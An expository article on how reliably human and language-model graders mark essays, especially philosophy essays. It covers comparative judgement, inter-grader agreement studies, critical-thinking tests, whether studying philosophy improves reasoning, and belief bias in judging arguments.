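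Comparing philosophy essays would take even longer. At the same reading speed, comparing two 2,000-word essays takes about 13 minutes. If each of 50 essays appears in 14 comparisons, the judges must make 350 comparisons, which would take nearly 80 hours, although they could save time on essays they had already read. Students would receive a rank without an explanation. The method makes more sense for a research project with short texts and many judges than for an ordinary course.

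### Is its reported reliability inflated?

Supporters of adaptive comparative judgement have reported very high reliability. In *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012) reported 0.97 for 564 geography essays and 23 judges. This statistic, called scale separation reliability, estimates how much of the variance in the essays' scores is real rather than error. In the portfolio trial, the scores had a standard deviation of almost 3 and a typical error of 0.67. Dividing the error by the standard deviation and squaring the result gives an error share of about 5%, or a reliability of 0.95.

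*The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) used simulations to show that adaptive pairing can inflate this number substantially. The simulations produced values above 0.8 even from random data, where the true reliability is zero. Suppose judges toss a coin for every pair. An essay that wins its first four tosses moves to the top of the provisional ranking, and the software then matches it mainly with other early winners. It wins about half of those matches, as the model predicts for a top essay facing its equals. It rarely meets the essays at the bottom, so there is little evidence to correct the mistake.

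The same problem occurs with real essays. For the 150 English essays, the reported reliability was 0.97 with adaptive comparisons and 0.72 with random pairing, but the random comparisons predicted the students' other results slightly better. Benton and Gallacher concluded that the adaptive figure was not credible.

The case nearest to philosophy, and the most worrying, involves essays from Theory of Knowledge, an International Baccalaureate course about what knowledge is and how people acquire it. Kimbell reports that two groups of judges ranked the same essays, with a reported reliability of 0.95. If that figure were right and both groups valued the same things, the rankings should have correlated at about 0.95, but they correlated at 0.64. In two studies of mathematics work that used the same software, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.87, close to the reported reliability of about 0.9.

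Besides adaptive pairing, differences in judges' ideas of quality can make the statistic too high, according to Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma in *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment*. Such differences seem likely with philosophical essays. An organizer can check for this by splitting the judges into two groups and correlating their rankings, as the International Baccalaureate study did.

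The two sides have settled part of the dispute. The software's developers accepted in 2018 that the original version could inflate reliability, and recommended matching essays that were further apart in quality. When Kimbell, who worked on the original project, asked about the new settings, Bramley agreed that they would remove the inflation after 15 rounds of judging, with each essay compared at least once per round. But Bramley still asked whether adaptive pairing was worth the trouble when random pairing is safe and only somewhat slower.

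### One mark or several from a model judge

In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, a 2026 paper for the computational science conference ICCS, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska asked whether model judges agree with people better on one overall mark or on several separate ones. They tested five downloadable models, from Meta's Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS families, on three collections of student essays. The table gives quadratic weighted kappa for the best model, a mid-sized Llama, with two kinds of instructions.

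| Essays | Human marks | Names of criteria or scale only | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24,728 persuasive essays by American school students | One overall mark | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 6,482 essays by learners of English | Six criteria | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| 8,487 essays by learners of English | Three criteria | 0.41 | 0.39 |

The model agreed with people most on the overall mark. The full rubric also improved agreement on that mark, but reduced it on the separate criteria, sometimes slightly and sometimes clearly. Kucia and colleagues suspect that long descriptions of several criteria interfere with one another, though they didn't test this.

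The comparison is weaker than it looks because the overall marks and the separate marks belong to different essays by different kinds of writers. Much of the gap in the six-criterion collection also comes from the marks for language. When the model had only the names of the criteria, its kappa was 0.57 for cohesion, slightly above the 0.53 for the overall mark with similarly brief instructions. Its kappa for grammar was only 0.20, and it marked grammar about a point lower than people did on a five-point scale. A philosophy instructor could ignore the grammar mark or correct for the strictness. The content marks in the three-criterion collection are a more serious problem. They were about right on average, but kappa was only 0.39, so the model often marked individual essays too high or too low.

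A fairer test would have people and models mark the same philosophy essays both ways. It would also need newer models. Kucia and colleagues left out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, and the strongest systems of late 2026 are far more capable than any of the five they tested.

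## How far human graders agree with one another

The best model in Kucia and colleagues' study reached a kappa of 0.60 with human marks on school essays. If two people grading the same essays would also reach 0.60, the model does as well as a second human grader, but if they would reach 0.85, it does much worse. The best-known evidence on human agreement about philosophy essays is a French study from the 1930s. Most of the later and larger studies are about other subjects.

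### The French examination study

French students take the baccalauréat at the end of secondary school, and examiners mark its papers out of 20. In the 1930s the physiologist Henri Laugier and his collaborator Dagmar Weinberg studied this marking as part of an international inquiry into examinations. Suchaut (2008), in *La loterie des notes au bac*, reports that they gave 100 scripts in six subjects to five examiners, and that about 30% of candidates could pass or fail depending on who marked them. The largest gap between two marks for the same script was 13 points in French, 12 in philosophy and Latin, 9 in mathematics and 8 in physics, according to a summary of exam research from DSDEN 74, the state education office for Haute-Savoie. These are the worst cases, so they are a poor guide to how much marks varied on a typical script.

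Laugier and Weinberg also estimated that a stable mark would take 127 graders in philosophy, 78 in French composition and 13 in mathematics. Later writers often cite these numbers as evidence that marking philosophy is hopeless. We need the formula used to calculate the numbers to assess that argument.

### How many graders are enough

Leclercq, Nicaise and Demeuse (2004), in *Docimologie critique*, explain that Laugier and Weinberg treated the average of many independent marks as a script's "true" mark, and used the Spearman–Brown formula to work out how many marks they needed. If one grader's reliability is r, the reliability R of the average of m graders is

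R = m × r / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Suppose r is 0.5, so that half of the variance in one grader's marks comes from real differences between essays and half from error. Averaging nine independent marks divides the error variance by nine and does not change the real differences. The formula then gives 9 × 0.5 / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 4.5 / 5 = 0.9. Two graders would reach 0.67 and four would reach 0.80, so each extra grader adds less than the one before.

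In practice, r is usually the average correlation between pairs of graders, which is the reliability of one grader. Leclercq and colleagues treat it as the reliability of the whole group in an example where four graders have an average correlation of 0.87. They conclude that 12 graders would reach a reliability of 0.953, but three would be enough.

The formula can also be turned around to find the number of graders for a chosen target:

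m = R × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − R))

The estimate of one grader's reliability depends heavily on how reliable the average mark has to be. DSDEN 74 defines a stable mark only as an average that one more mark would not noticeably change, which could mean a reliability of 0.95 or 0.99. The table shows how reliable one grader must have been in each case.

| Subject | Graders needed | One grader's reliability if the target was 0.95 | One grader's reliability if the target was 0.99 |
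|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | 127 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| French composition | 78 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| English | 28 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Latin translation | 19 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Physics | 16 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| Mathematics | 13 | 0.59 | 0.88 |

The last column is easier to believe. Its figure for philosophy, 0.44, is close to the 0.43 that Han and Huang found for a single grader of argumentative essays, while 0.13 would mean that philosophy examiners hardly agreed at all. If 0.44 is right, 12 graders would be enough for a reliability of 0.90, and the other 115 only raise it to 0.99. Twelve is still far more than any department can afford, but much less alarming than 127. On these estimates, philosophy needs about ten times as many graders as mathematics, whatever the target reliability.

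Reliability also limits how well a model judge can appear to do. Even a perfect judge can expect a correlation with a set of marks no higher than the square root of their reliability. If one instructor's marks have a reliability of 0.5, a model that always gave the true mark would correlate with them at only about 0.71, and a second instructor's marks would correlate with them at about 0.5. A model that reaches 0.6 therefore correlates with the first instructor's marks better than a typical colleague would, although it may still make many mistakes. Against the average of nine such instructors, a perfect judge could reach 0.95, so using several graders per essay makes it much easier to tell a good model from a mediocre one.

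This assumes that the graders are about equally reliable and make independent errors. If all nine are too impressed by fluent prose, averaging their grades won't remove that error, and it will inflate the formula's estimate of reliability.

### Modern examinations in England and France

Ofqual, England's exam regulator, has much more data than Laugier and Weinberg had. Exam boards there secretly include in each examiner's workload some scripts or answers that senior examiners have already marked, typically about one in 20. Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, in *Marking consistency metrics*, used 16.4 million comparisons, nearly all from these checks, to estimate the probability that a candidate gets the "definitive" grade, the one the senior examiners' marks would produce. They covered 19 widely taken subjects but not philosophy, to which the closest is probably religious studies. The table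 gives the average probability for a single exam paper in some of these subjects.

| Subject | Probability of the definitive grade |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.88 |
| Chemistry | 0.86 |
| Psychology | 0.64 |
| Religious studies | 0.62 |
| Economics | 0.58 |
| History | 0.51 |
| English literature | 0.51 |
| English language and literature | 0.45 |

A full qualification combines several papers, and errors on different papers partly cancel out. The probability that a candidate gets the definitive grade for a whole qualification ranges from 0.52 for one in English language and literature to 0.96 for one in mathematics. In every qualification, at least 95% of candidates get the definitive grade or one next to it.

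These probabilities can't be compared directly with reliability coefficients, because they also depend on how far apart the grade boundaries are. A two-mark error will usually leave the grade unchanged if a B covers 12 marks, but will often change it if a B covers four. An exam can therefore look better on this measure just because it spreads candidates out more.

In Suchaut's own experiment, 66 economics teachers in two French regions each marked three baccalauréat scripts. The highest and lowest marks for the same script differed by 9 to 11 points out of 20. One script had received a 9 in the real exam. Of the 34 teachers who marked it again, six gave it 6 or less and seven gave it 12 or more. On average, the teachers did recognize the best script in each set. Suchaut's figures imply a reliability for one grader of about 0.42 in one region and 0.67 in the other, but both estimates are imprecise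 because each region had only three scripts.

### Four scripts in Besançon

The Académie de Besançon's *Bilan atelier 4* describes a workshop in which four philosophy teachers marked the same four scripts from the 2023 baccalauréat. The scripts were short essays on whether knowledge harms sensibility, from an exam that combines literature and philosophy. Three teachers ranked script 2 best, followed by scripts 1, 3 and 4. The fourth teacher put script 1 ahead of script 2 but otherwise agreed.

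This high agreement is limited evidence, because four scripts make only six pairs and two of the scripts were clearly weaker than the others. The teachers disagreed about the only close pair, scripts 1 and 2. A class set of 50 essays has 1,225 pairs, many of them close. The teachers' marks also varied more than their rankings. Before settling on final marks, they gave script 2 between 6 and 8 out of 10. The group settled on 8 for its many references and its attempt to approach the question from several angles.

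The baccalauréat examiners had given the same script 8 out of 20 in the real exam, while the workshop gave it 14 once literature teachers had added their mark. For each of the other three scripts, the two marks differed by two points or less. The workshop's report suggests that examiners tend to be too harsh on fairly good scripts and to look for extra points in weak ones. That may be true, but one script is very little evidence for it.

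### Second markers, meetings and sample scripts

If each grader has a reliability of 0.5, averaging two marks raises it to 0.67. Laugier and Weinberg thought this gain too small to make double marking worthwhile, but it is a large improvement for students near a grade boundary. When two examiners for an English exam board mark an answer without seeing each other's marks, some boards award the higher mark if the two are close, instead of averaging them, according to Rhead and colleagues. Others award the senior examiner's mark. If each examiner's error is typically two points, the higher of two marks will be about 1.1 points too high on average. When the senior examiner's mark is used, the candidate still gets one person's mark, though comparing the two can reveal an examiner who needs more training.

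Moderation meetings mostly deal with differences in strictness. Martin (2002) recounts in *Aux origines de la « science des examens » (1920-1940)* that a French minister urged examiners in 1937 to meet and agree on a common scale. France now holds one meeting to agree on standards and another after marking to compare results. Under rules published by the Académie d'Orléans-Tours, the panel at the second meeting can compare graders' averages and spreads, reread scripts, and raise or lower marks. Pommiers (2023) reports in *Bac, l'harmonisation des notes en question* that the panels receive these statistics for every grader in the region. According to a document from the Assemblée nationale, graders' averages for one set of exams normally had to be no more than one point below the regional average.

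A rule like that brings graders' averages closer together, but two graders who both average 9 out of 20 can still rank the same scripts in opposite orders. When philosophy examiners in French Guiana met after marking in 2017, they saw no need to adjust any marks, and the Académie de Guyane (2017) concluded that the marking had been harmonious enough. Similar averages could have given that impression even if the examiners disagreed about individual essays. Several examiners would have to mark the same scripts to show whether they agreed.

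For Han and Huang's raters, a perfect correction for strictness would have raised one grader's reliability from 0.43 to 0.52, but averaging two graders' marks would have given 0.60. In Suchaut's experiment, teachers who were strict with one script were not consistently strict with the others, so raising or lowering all of a teacher's marks by the same amount would have fixed very little.

Shared sample scripts show graders what a given mark looks like, so they can affect how graders rank scripts as well as the average mark they give. Sample scripts made raters' marks much more alike in the Dutch experiment by Bouwer and colleagues, but training with them doesn't make all subjects equally easy to mark. In *Marking consistency studies*, Holmes, Morin and colleagues had up to eight examiners mark the same 100 scripts for each of 23 exam papers from England. The examiners had first practised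 on shared scripts and compared their marks with the principal examiner's, but consistency still varied substantially between subjects. The principal examiners then reviewed the marking, and the researchers left out any examiner whose work the principal examiners rated as problematic. That removed 14 of the 59 examiners in English literature and none of the 24 in mathematics, so the remaining literature examiners probably agreed more than the full group had.

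Graders can still disagree widely when they use a more detailed marking scheme, even in mathematics. DSDEN 74 describes a French group that spent more than 15 hours agreeing on a 120-point scheme in 1975. Graders still gave one script marks ranging from 4 to 13 out of 20. Each could justify their mark, and the group could not decide who was right.

### Careless errors and different standards

Two instructors may give the same essay 14 and 8 because one of them overlooked the student's reply to the main objection. She will probably change her mark if a colleague points it out. But both may have read every line and still disagree about whether a broad, untidy discussion is better than a narrow, clear one, and rereading the essay won't settle that. Script 2 in Besançon seems to be such a disagreement. The workshop teachers and the baccalauréat examiners all noticed how much the student knew,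 but the teachers rewarded her for it, while the examiners marked her down because she hadn't connected it to the question.

Researchers can estimate how much of graders' disagreement comes from different standards and how much from inconsistency by asking them to mark the same essays again after they have forgotten the first marks. If a grader agrees much more closely with her own earlier marks than with her colleagues' marks, they probably have different standards. If not, most of the disagreement is inconsistency. Laugier and Weinberg tried this with a physiology professor who re-marked 37 scripts after three and a half years. His new marks correlated with his old ones at 0.58, and with two colleagues' marks at 0.59 and 0.56, so there was almost no sign of a personal standard. They then gave the scripts to a young woman who had finished secondary school but knew nothing about the topic,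 and her marks correlated with the experts' at 0.51. The experts' marks apparently reflected, in part, qualities she could recognize without being able to judge the physiology.

History examiners were inconsistent as well. Leclercq and colleagues cite a British study from 1935 in which 14 historians marked 15 scripts a second time, 12 to 19 months after the first. They changed their verdict, such as pass or fail, in 92 of 210 cases. The order of the scripts can cause some of this inconsistency. In another experiment they cite, a few scripts that graders had rated 3 on a five-point scale averaged 2.4 when the researcher mixed them with better scripts and 3.87 when mixed with worse ones. No theory of good writing could justify that difference. Philosophers may be more consistent with themselves than physiologists and historians, since many have firm views about what a good argument is, but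 this would need to be tested in the same way. Firm views can also do harm if a grader marks an essay down because she rejects its conclusion.

Averaging the marks of several graders helps with careless errors but doesn't resolve differences in standards. Careless errors tend to cancel out, so the average comes closer to the mark each grader would have given when marking carefully. But if half of a department would give a clear but unambitious essay 8 out of 10 and the other half would give it 5, the average of many graders will be about 6.5, a mark that none of them thinks is right. Hiring more people who value ambition would lower that average, even though the essay stayed the same.

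Ofqual's figures can't separate marking errors from legitimate differences in judgment. Rhead and colleagues accept that some answers may deserve more than one legitimate mark, but the exam boards record only the definitive one, so a defensible alternative counts as an inconsistency. Anyone who tests a model judge on philosophy essays has the same problem unless they keep each instructor's marks and reasons. If they keep only an average of 6.5 for an essay, a model that gives it 8 seems to have made an error, even if half of the department would agree with the model.

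## Standardized critical-thinking tests and what their scores mean

When instructors disagree about an essay, a score from outside the department could help show whose marks to trust. Critical-thinking tests might provide one, because their publishers say they measure how well people analyse and evaluate arguments on any subject. Some also come with a scoring guide that instructors could use as a rubric. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Critical Thinking* lists eight standardized tests of these skills. Most of the research on them concerns students in general or trainees in fields such as nursing, and very little concerns philosophy.

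### What candidates do

In the Ennis–Weir Critical Thinking Essay Test, published in 1985, the candidate reads a letter to the newspaper of a fictional town called Moorburg. The letter's writer wants to ban overnight street parking and gives eight numbered arguments, most of them bad. The candidate has 40 minutes to write nine paragraphs, one on each argument and one on the whole letter. A grader gives each of the first eight paragraphs between −1 and 3 points and the last between −1 and 5, so the total ranges from −9 to 29.

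The Watson–Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal is a multiple-choice test whose standard form has 80 questions and takes up to an hour. Candidates judge inferences, spot assumptions, make deductions, interpret information and evaluate arguments. In an invented example, the candidate reads "We should keep our promises to the dead, because they cared about them" and decides whether the speaker assumes that what dead people cared about still matters. Answering yes earns a point. The candidate doesn't have to say whether the assumption is true, which is the question a philosophy essay would start with.

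The California Critical Thinking Skills Test has 34 multiple-choice questions about short scenarios and takes 45 minutes. The Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment describes 25 everyday situations and covers probability and decision-making as well as argument. In its longer version, candidates answer some questions in their own words and choose, rank or rate prepared answers for the rest.

The Collegiate Learning Assessment, or CLA+, begins with an hour-long performance task in which candidates read a few documents about a practical problem and write a recommendation based on the evidence. They then have half an hour to answer 25 multiple-choice questions. Scorers give the recommendation separate marks for its analysis, the effectiveness of the writing and its mechanics.

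AAC&U, an American association of colleges and universities, publishes a critical-thinking rubric that instructors can apply to ordinary coursework. It describes four levels for how well a student explains an issue, uses evidence, examines assumptions and context, takes a position, and draws conclusions. It is the closest of the six to the philosophy rubrics. At the top level, the student's position has to acknowledge its own limits and incorporate other points of view, but the rubric has no separate criterion for validity or for answering the strongest objection. *Assessing Critical Thinking in Higher Education* (Liu, Frankel and Roohr, 2014), a review for the testing organization ETS, cites a study in which raters using this rubric agreed perfectly only 36% of the time. That figure measures perfect agreement among several raters at once, which is less common than perfect agreement between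 two.

### Scoring one paragraph

The sixth argument in the Moorburg letter describes a one-day experiment in which the police chief put up signs on a busy street banning parking from 2 a.m. to 6 a.m. The street had no accidents during those four hours, although there had been more than 400 there in the past year. The letter's writer says this proves that the town should ban overnight parking.

The argument is weak. The table applies the test's scale to some invented answers.

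| Candidate's answer | Points | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "This is strong evidence, because the police understand traffic." | −1 | Wrong verdict |
| No comment on the argument | 0 | No response |
| "This argument is weak." | 1 | Right verdict without a reason |
| "This is weak, because one day is too short." | 2 | Right verdict, partly justified |
| "This is weak, because one day is too short and we don't know how many accidents happen at those hours when parking is allowed." | 3 | Right verdict, well justified |

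The best answer is right about the missing comparison. Four hundred accidents a year is about 1.1 a day, or 0.18 in an average four-hour period. If accidents were equally likely at any hour, about 83% of four-hour periods would have no accidents, with or without signs. Traffic is presumably light at 3 a.m., so the real figure for that period is probably higher.

Graders still have to decide whether a reason deserves two points or three, but they agree well. *Supplement to the Test/Manual Entitled the Ennis-Weir Critical Thinking Essay Test* (Ennis, 2005) reports correlations between graders of 0.72 to 0.99 in college groups. The comparable figure for Han and Huang's argumentative essays was 0.52. The difference is unsurprising because every Ennis–Weir candidate discusses the same eight arguments, and the graders know in advance what is wrong with them. A philosophy department could write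 a similar grading guide for an assignment in which the whole class criticizes one short text, but not for essays in which students choose their own thesis.

A guide like this can also measure whether candidates know what to look for. Ennis describes an experiment in which Norris and Hollett gave three versions of the test to 64 high-school students in Newfoundland. Students with the ordinary version averaged 8.8 points, and those who also got general advice such as "think of alternatives" averaged 9.4. A third group got a specific hint after each argument, such as to consider other explanations for the police chief's result, and averaged 14.5. Apparently, many students could see the flaws but did not look for them without a hint. An instructor who hands out a detailed rubric before an essay may be giving the same kind of help.

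### Do the tests measure the same thing?

Part of the evidence for a test's validity is how well its questions cover the skill it is meant to measure. The California test grew out of a project in which Peter Facione asked 46 experts to exchange opinions until they agreed on a definition of critical thinking. Their definition has six skills: interpretation, analysis, evaluation, inference, explanation and self-regulation. The version of the test that Liu and colleagues describe has no separate score for explanation or self-regulation, which are hard to measure with multiple-choice questions. Diane Halpern's definition includes any thinking skills that make a desirable outcome more likely, so her test covers decisions and probability. Because the definitions differ, either test could fit its own definition well and the other one poorly.

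If the tests measure one ability, people who do well on one should do well on the others. About 190 undergraduates in an educational psychology course took both the Ennis–Weir and Watson–Glaser tests, and their scores correlated at only 0.37. Their scores on the verbal part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, correlated with the Ennis–Weir at 0.40 and with the Watson–Glaser at 0.43. So each critical-thinking test correlated at least as strongly with a general test of verbal ability as with the other. Holding SAT verbal scores constant leaves a correlation of about 0.24 between the two critical-thinking tests, which suggests that they have only a little in common besides verbal ability.

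The tests correlated at 0.37. Ennis expected a low correlation because the tests use different definitions of critical thinking and only one requires candidates to write. The format is probably not the main reason, since Liu and colleagues cite a review of 63 studies in which multiple-choice and written questions on the same content correlated at more than 0.9. Random error also lowers the correlation, but two tests of the same ability, each with a reliability of 0.7, should still correlate at about 0.7.

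A third kind of evidence is whether scores predict later outcomes. Among 84 analysts at a government agency, Watson–Glaser scores correlated at 0.32 to 0.52 with supervisors' ratings of their work, after correction for unreliability in the ratings. Nursing students who passed their licensing exam had scored about one standard deviation higher on the California test at entry than those who failed. In a study of 131 students and other adults, people with higher Halpern scores reported fewer bad events in their lives. The Halpern study didn't control for general ability, so it can't show that critical thinking was the reason. Liu and colleagues say this problem affects much of the research, and they endorse a proposal by Nathan Kuncel to test whether critical-thinking scores predict success better than general ability alone does.

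The table gives the main figures from Ennis and from Liu and colleagues. A dash means that they give no comparable figure.

| Test or rubric | Reliability or agreement | Correlation with tests of general ability | Correlation with grades | Correlation with other outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ennis–Weir | 0.72 to 0.99 between graders, college groups | SAT verbal 0.40, SAT maths 0.28 | 0.28 | – |
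| Watson–Glaser | 0.17 to 0.74 for subscores | SAT verbal 0.43, SAT maths 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.62 | 0.32 to 0.52 with job ratings |
| California | 0.21 to 0.51 for subscores | – | 0.45 | 0.30 to 0.47 with dental hygiene board exams |
| Halpern | – | SAT verbal 0.58, SAT maths 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.38 with negative life events |
| CLA+ | 0.43 for the performance task, 0.87 for the whole test | – | – | – |
| AAC&U rubric | 36% perfect agreement | – | – | – |

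Subscores are too unreliable for an instructor to tell a student from them that she is good at analysis but poor at inference. The CLA+ performance task, the part most like an essay, is much less reliable than the whole test. Written answers also cost more to score. Liu and colleagues cite a 1993 estimate that scoring ten written answers cost about $30, while multiple-choice questions could reach the same reliability for one cent.

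Some of these figures may also be too favourable. Liu and colleagues report that independent researchers tend to find lower quality than a test's authors do. Ennis co-wrote the Ennis–Weir test and compiled most of the results for it, although other researchers carried out most of the studies.

### Whether teaching raises the scores

Scores on a valid test should also rise when people learn to think more critically. According to Hatcher's *The Institutional Assessment of Critical Thinking*, the largest set of Ennis–Weir results comes from a fifteen-year testing programme at Baker University in Kansas. Over five of those years, 977 first-year students took a two-semester course that combined critical thinking with writing. Their average rose from 7.5 to 12.8 points, or about 0.9 standard deviations. Among the 387 who retook the test as seniors, the average rose from 7.9 to 16.0. Another 44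 students took deductive logic in their first year, and their average fell from 11.2 to 9.5 by their senior year. The logic students started with higher scores, so the two groups were not equivalent.

Ennis argues that the overall pattern of results supports the test, because scores rose after courses in critical thinking and not after other courses. But this argument depends on which courses count as critical-thinking courses. In one study, two groups of high-school students scored lower after learning persuasive writing. Ennis replies that persuading people is a different aim from getting things right, and that symbolic logic goes far beyond what critical thinking requires. He had published work on this conception long before, so he didn't invent it to explain away bad results. Still, someone who believes that logic courses improve critical thinking could take the same scores as evidence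 against the test.

Some gains may also reflect practice with the format or better English. In Jamaica, 33 schoolgirls who had practised on a letter similar to the Moorburg letter averaged 7.8, while 32 who had not averaged 1.4. The average score of 60 Malay students at an American university rose from 1.9 to 11.4 during a critical-thinking course, but they were also taking English classes.

Only one study in Ennis's collection tested a general philosophy course. The scores of 21 gifted high-school seniors rose from 17.1 to 21.0 after an introduction to philosophy, while those of 39 gifted students in an advanced English course rose from 14.8 to 17.0. The philosophy students gained 1.7 points more, but with groups this small, that is slight evidence that the course helped.

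### Does studying philosophy improve scores?

Philosophy departments often tell prospective students that studying philosophy improves critical thinking. *Does Philosophy Improve Critical Thinking Skills?* (Álvarez Ortiz, 2007) is a meta-analysis of earlier studies. Students' scores rose while they studied philosophy, but the evidence was too weak to show that they improved more than other university students. Students improved more in courses with plenty of practice in argument mapping (drawing diagrams of how reasons support a claim).

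A later review, *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?* (Prinzing and Vazquez, 2024), reached a similar conclusion. It found that philosophers reason more logically than other people and are more reflective and open-minded, but it found no good evidence that studying philosophy was the cause. Students in the first week of an introductory philosophy course already scored far above the population average on a test of reflection. The obvious alternative explanation is that good reasoners choose philosophy.

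In *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers*, Prinzing and Vazquez (2025) then tried to separate selection from learning with a much larger dataset. They used surveys of 649,511 American students, including 4,843 philosophy majors, at 804 colleges and universities. Students answered at the start of their first year and again at the end of their last. They reported their SAT scores, and the earlier cohorts also reported their scores on the GRE, used for graduate school admission, and the LSAT, used for law school admission. Later cohorts answered questions about their own habits of mind, such as curiosity, and their openness to other views.

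A student whose SAT verbal score was one standard deviation higher had 57% greater odds of majoring in philosophy. To account for this selection, Prinzing and Vazquez compared students' final scores after adjusting for their scores at entry. In effect, they tested whether philosophy majors did better on the GRE than other students who had started college with the same SAT scores.

| Outcome | Philosophy majors, adjusted | Other majors, adjusted | Difference in standard deviations | Rank of philosophy |
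|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRE Verbal | 573 | 540 | 0.48 | 1st of 57 majors |
| LSAT | 157 | 155 | 0.35 | 1st of 57 |
| GRE Quantitative | – | – | Not significant | 30th of 57 |
| Habits of mind (self-report) | – | – | 0.24 | 1st of 62 |
| Openness to other views (self-report) | – | – | 0.21 | 6th of 62 |

Philosophy majors did not do better on the GRE's quantitative section, which makes the other results more believable. If they were simply better at taking tests, or had worked harder in college, they should have done better on that section too.

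Not all students take the GRE or LSAT, so another possibility is that only the best philosophy majors do. If so, high SAT scores should be a stronger predictor of taking these tests among philosophy majors than among other students, but Prinzing and Vazquez found no sign of this. A second analysis that also accounted for family background, religion and politics gave nearly the same results.

Adjusting for SAT scores could miss part of the original difference because the scores contain errors, but this probably matters little. The odds of majoring in philosophy rise by 57% per standard deviation on the verbal test, which implies that future philosophy majors started roughly 0.45 standard deviations ahead. If a fifth of the variation in reported SAT scores were error, the adjustment would miss about a fifth of that lead, or 0.09 standard deviations, much less than the final difference of 0.48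 on the GRE.

A more serious problem is that the SAT has no section on logical reasoning, as Prinzing and Vazquez acknowledge. Students who were already good at logic could have chosen philosophy and then done well on the LSAT without having improved. Philosophy majors were also about three and a half times as likely as others to take the LSAT, and if more of them planned on law school from the start, they may have prepared harder for the test. Prinzing and Vazquez suggest giving students the same test, such as the California test, at the beginning and end of college.

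Farieta and Delprato matched Colombian trainee teachers who had studied philosophy with similar trainees who had not. The philosophy students did better on a test of reconstructing and evaluating the arguments in a text. Those skills are closer to what philosophy instructors grade than anything on the GRE.

Together, these studies make it likely that studying philosophy somewhat improves verbal and logical reasoning. *Are Fourth-Year College Students Better Critical Thinkers than Their First-Year Peers?* (Liu, Roohr and colleagues, 2021) reports that students in their last year of college do little better on a critical-thinking test than first-years. If that is right, the improvement from studying philosophy would be an achievement.

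### Using a test to check essay marks

Suppose a department gives its students a critical-thinking test and finds that the scores correlate with their essay marks at 0.30. That sounds like bad news for the marks, but random error alone would keep the correlation well below 1. If one instructor's marks have a reliability of 0.5 and the test has a reliability of 0.87, as the whole CLA+ does, the highest correlation to expect is

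√(0.5 × 0.87) = 0.66

Correcting for random error by dividing 0.30 by 0.66 raises the correlation to about 0.45. The department still couldn't tell whether the instructor rewards the wrong things or philosophy essays require skills that the test doesn't measure.

A department would learn more by comparing instructors. If two instructors' marks on the same essays correlate with test scores at 0.40 and a third's correlate at zero, the department has a reason to look at how the third one marks. The comparison would need a large class, because with 50 students chance can easily shift a correlation by 0.2.

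The tests leave out much of what philosophy essays require. The chapter *Critical Thinking about Critical Thinking Tests* explains that a machine-scored test of about 50 minutes needs manageable issues that require little background, and wording that allows only one interpretation. Philosophy essays often address less manageable issues that require more background, and part of the student's work is to show that a familiar sentence can mean two things. Ennis–Weir candidates write more freely, but they respond to one man's bad arguments about parking and don't have to choose a thesis or interpret a difficult text. CLA+ candidates build their own case, but from documents selected for them. None of the scoring guides would help a grader decide whether the student who wrote about promises to the dead needed to defend her premise that wronging people means making their lives go worse.

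An instructor can still borrow parts of a test. *Assessing students' critical thinking abilities via a systematic evaluation of essays* (2025) looked for evidence of abilities from a list by Ennis in 152 graduate assignments from an Australian business school. A philosophy instructor could use such a list to check whether an essay defines its terms or identifies an assumption, but she would then have to judge whether the definition is any good.

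### High scores by language models

Language models do well on some of these tests. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 163 on the LSAT, six points above the adjusted average for philosophy majors, and 169 out of 170 on the GRE's verbal section. On the GRE's essay tasks it scored 4 out of 6, about average for human candidates. Current models are far more capable, but the gap between GPT-4's verbal and essay scores shows why a high multiple-choice score is weak evidence of how well a model writes an argument.

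A person's test score is evidence about their other abilities because researchers have measured how the two correlate. The correlations with grades and job ratings in this section all come from humans and may not hold for models. Claude Opus 4, for example, wrote about a critique in the style of an examiner but badly misjudged it.

Models may also have been trained on the answers to the Ennis–Weir test. Ennis put the test and its scoring manual, which lists the mistakes in the Moorburg letter, on his website as a free download. A new letter with new mistakes would be a fairer test. To find out whether scores on it predict how well models criticize philosophical arguments, researchers would have to give many models both tasks and check whether the models that do best on one also do best on the other. If the strongest models all found every mistake in the letter, their scores could not be used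 to rank them.

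## Keeping the grader's opinion of the conclusion out of the mark

An instructor who thinks that the dead cannot be wronged may give an essay for that view a higher mark than an equally good essay against it. Psychologists use the term "belief bias" for judging an argument better because one accepts its conclusion. They have mostly studied it with three-sentence arguments. Researchers can use logic to check whether such an argument is valid, so they can tell when a person's opinion has led to a wrong answer.

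### Valid arguments for unbelievable conclusions

In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) gave 24 British undergraduates four short passages and asked whether a conclusion followed from each. Every passage contained a syllogism, an argument with two premises and a conclusion. The students had to assume that everything in the passage was true. Half of the arguments were valid and half were not, and half of each kind had a believable conclusion. The table gives the versions about cigarettes, slightly shortened.

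| Type | Premises | Conclusion | Students who accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. | Some addictive things are not cigarettes. | 92% |
| Valid, unbelievable | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. | Some cigarettes are not addictive. | 46% |
| Invalid, believable | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. | Some addictive things are not cigarettes. | 92% |
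| Invalid, unbelievable | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. | Some cigarettes are not addictive. | 8% |

The third argument is invalid because its premises could be true even if every addictive thing were an expensive cigarette. Students still accepted it as often as the valid argument for the same conclusion. They were right 92% of the time when logic and belief supported the same answer, and 27% of the time when the two conflicted. In two further experiments, with 64 and 32 undergraduates, about two thirds accepted the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, even when the instructions stressed that the conclusion had to follow logically.

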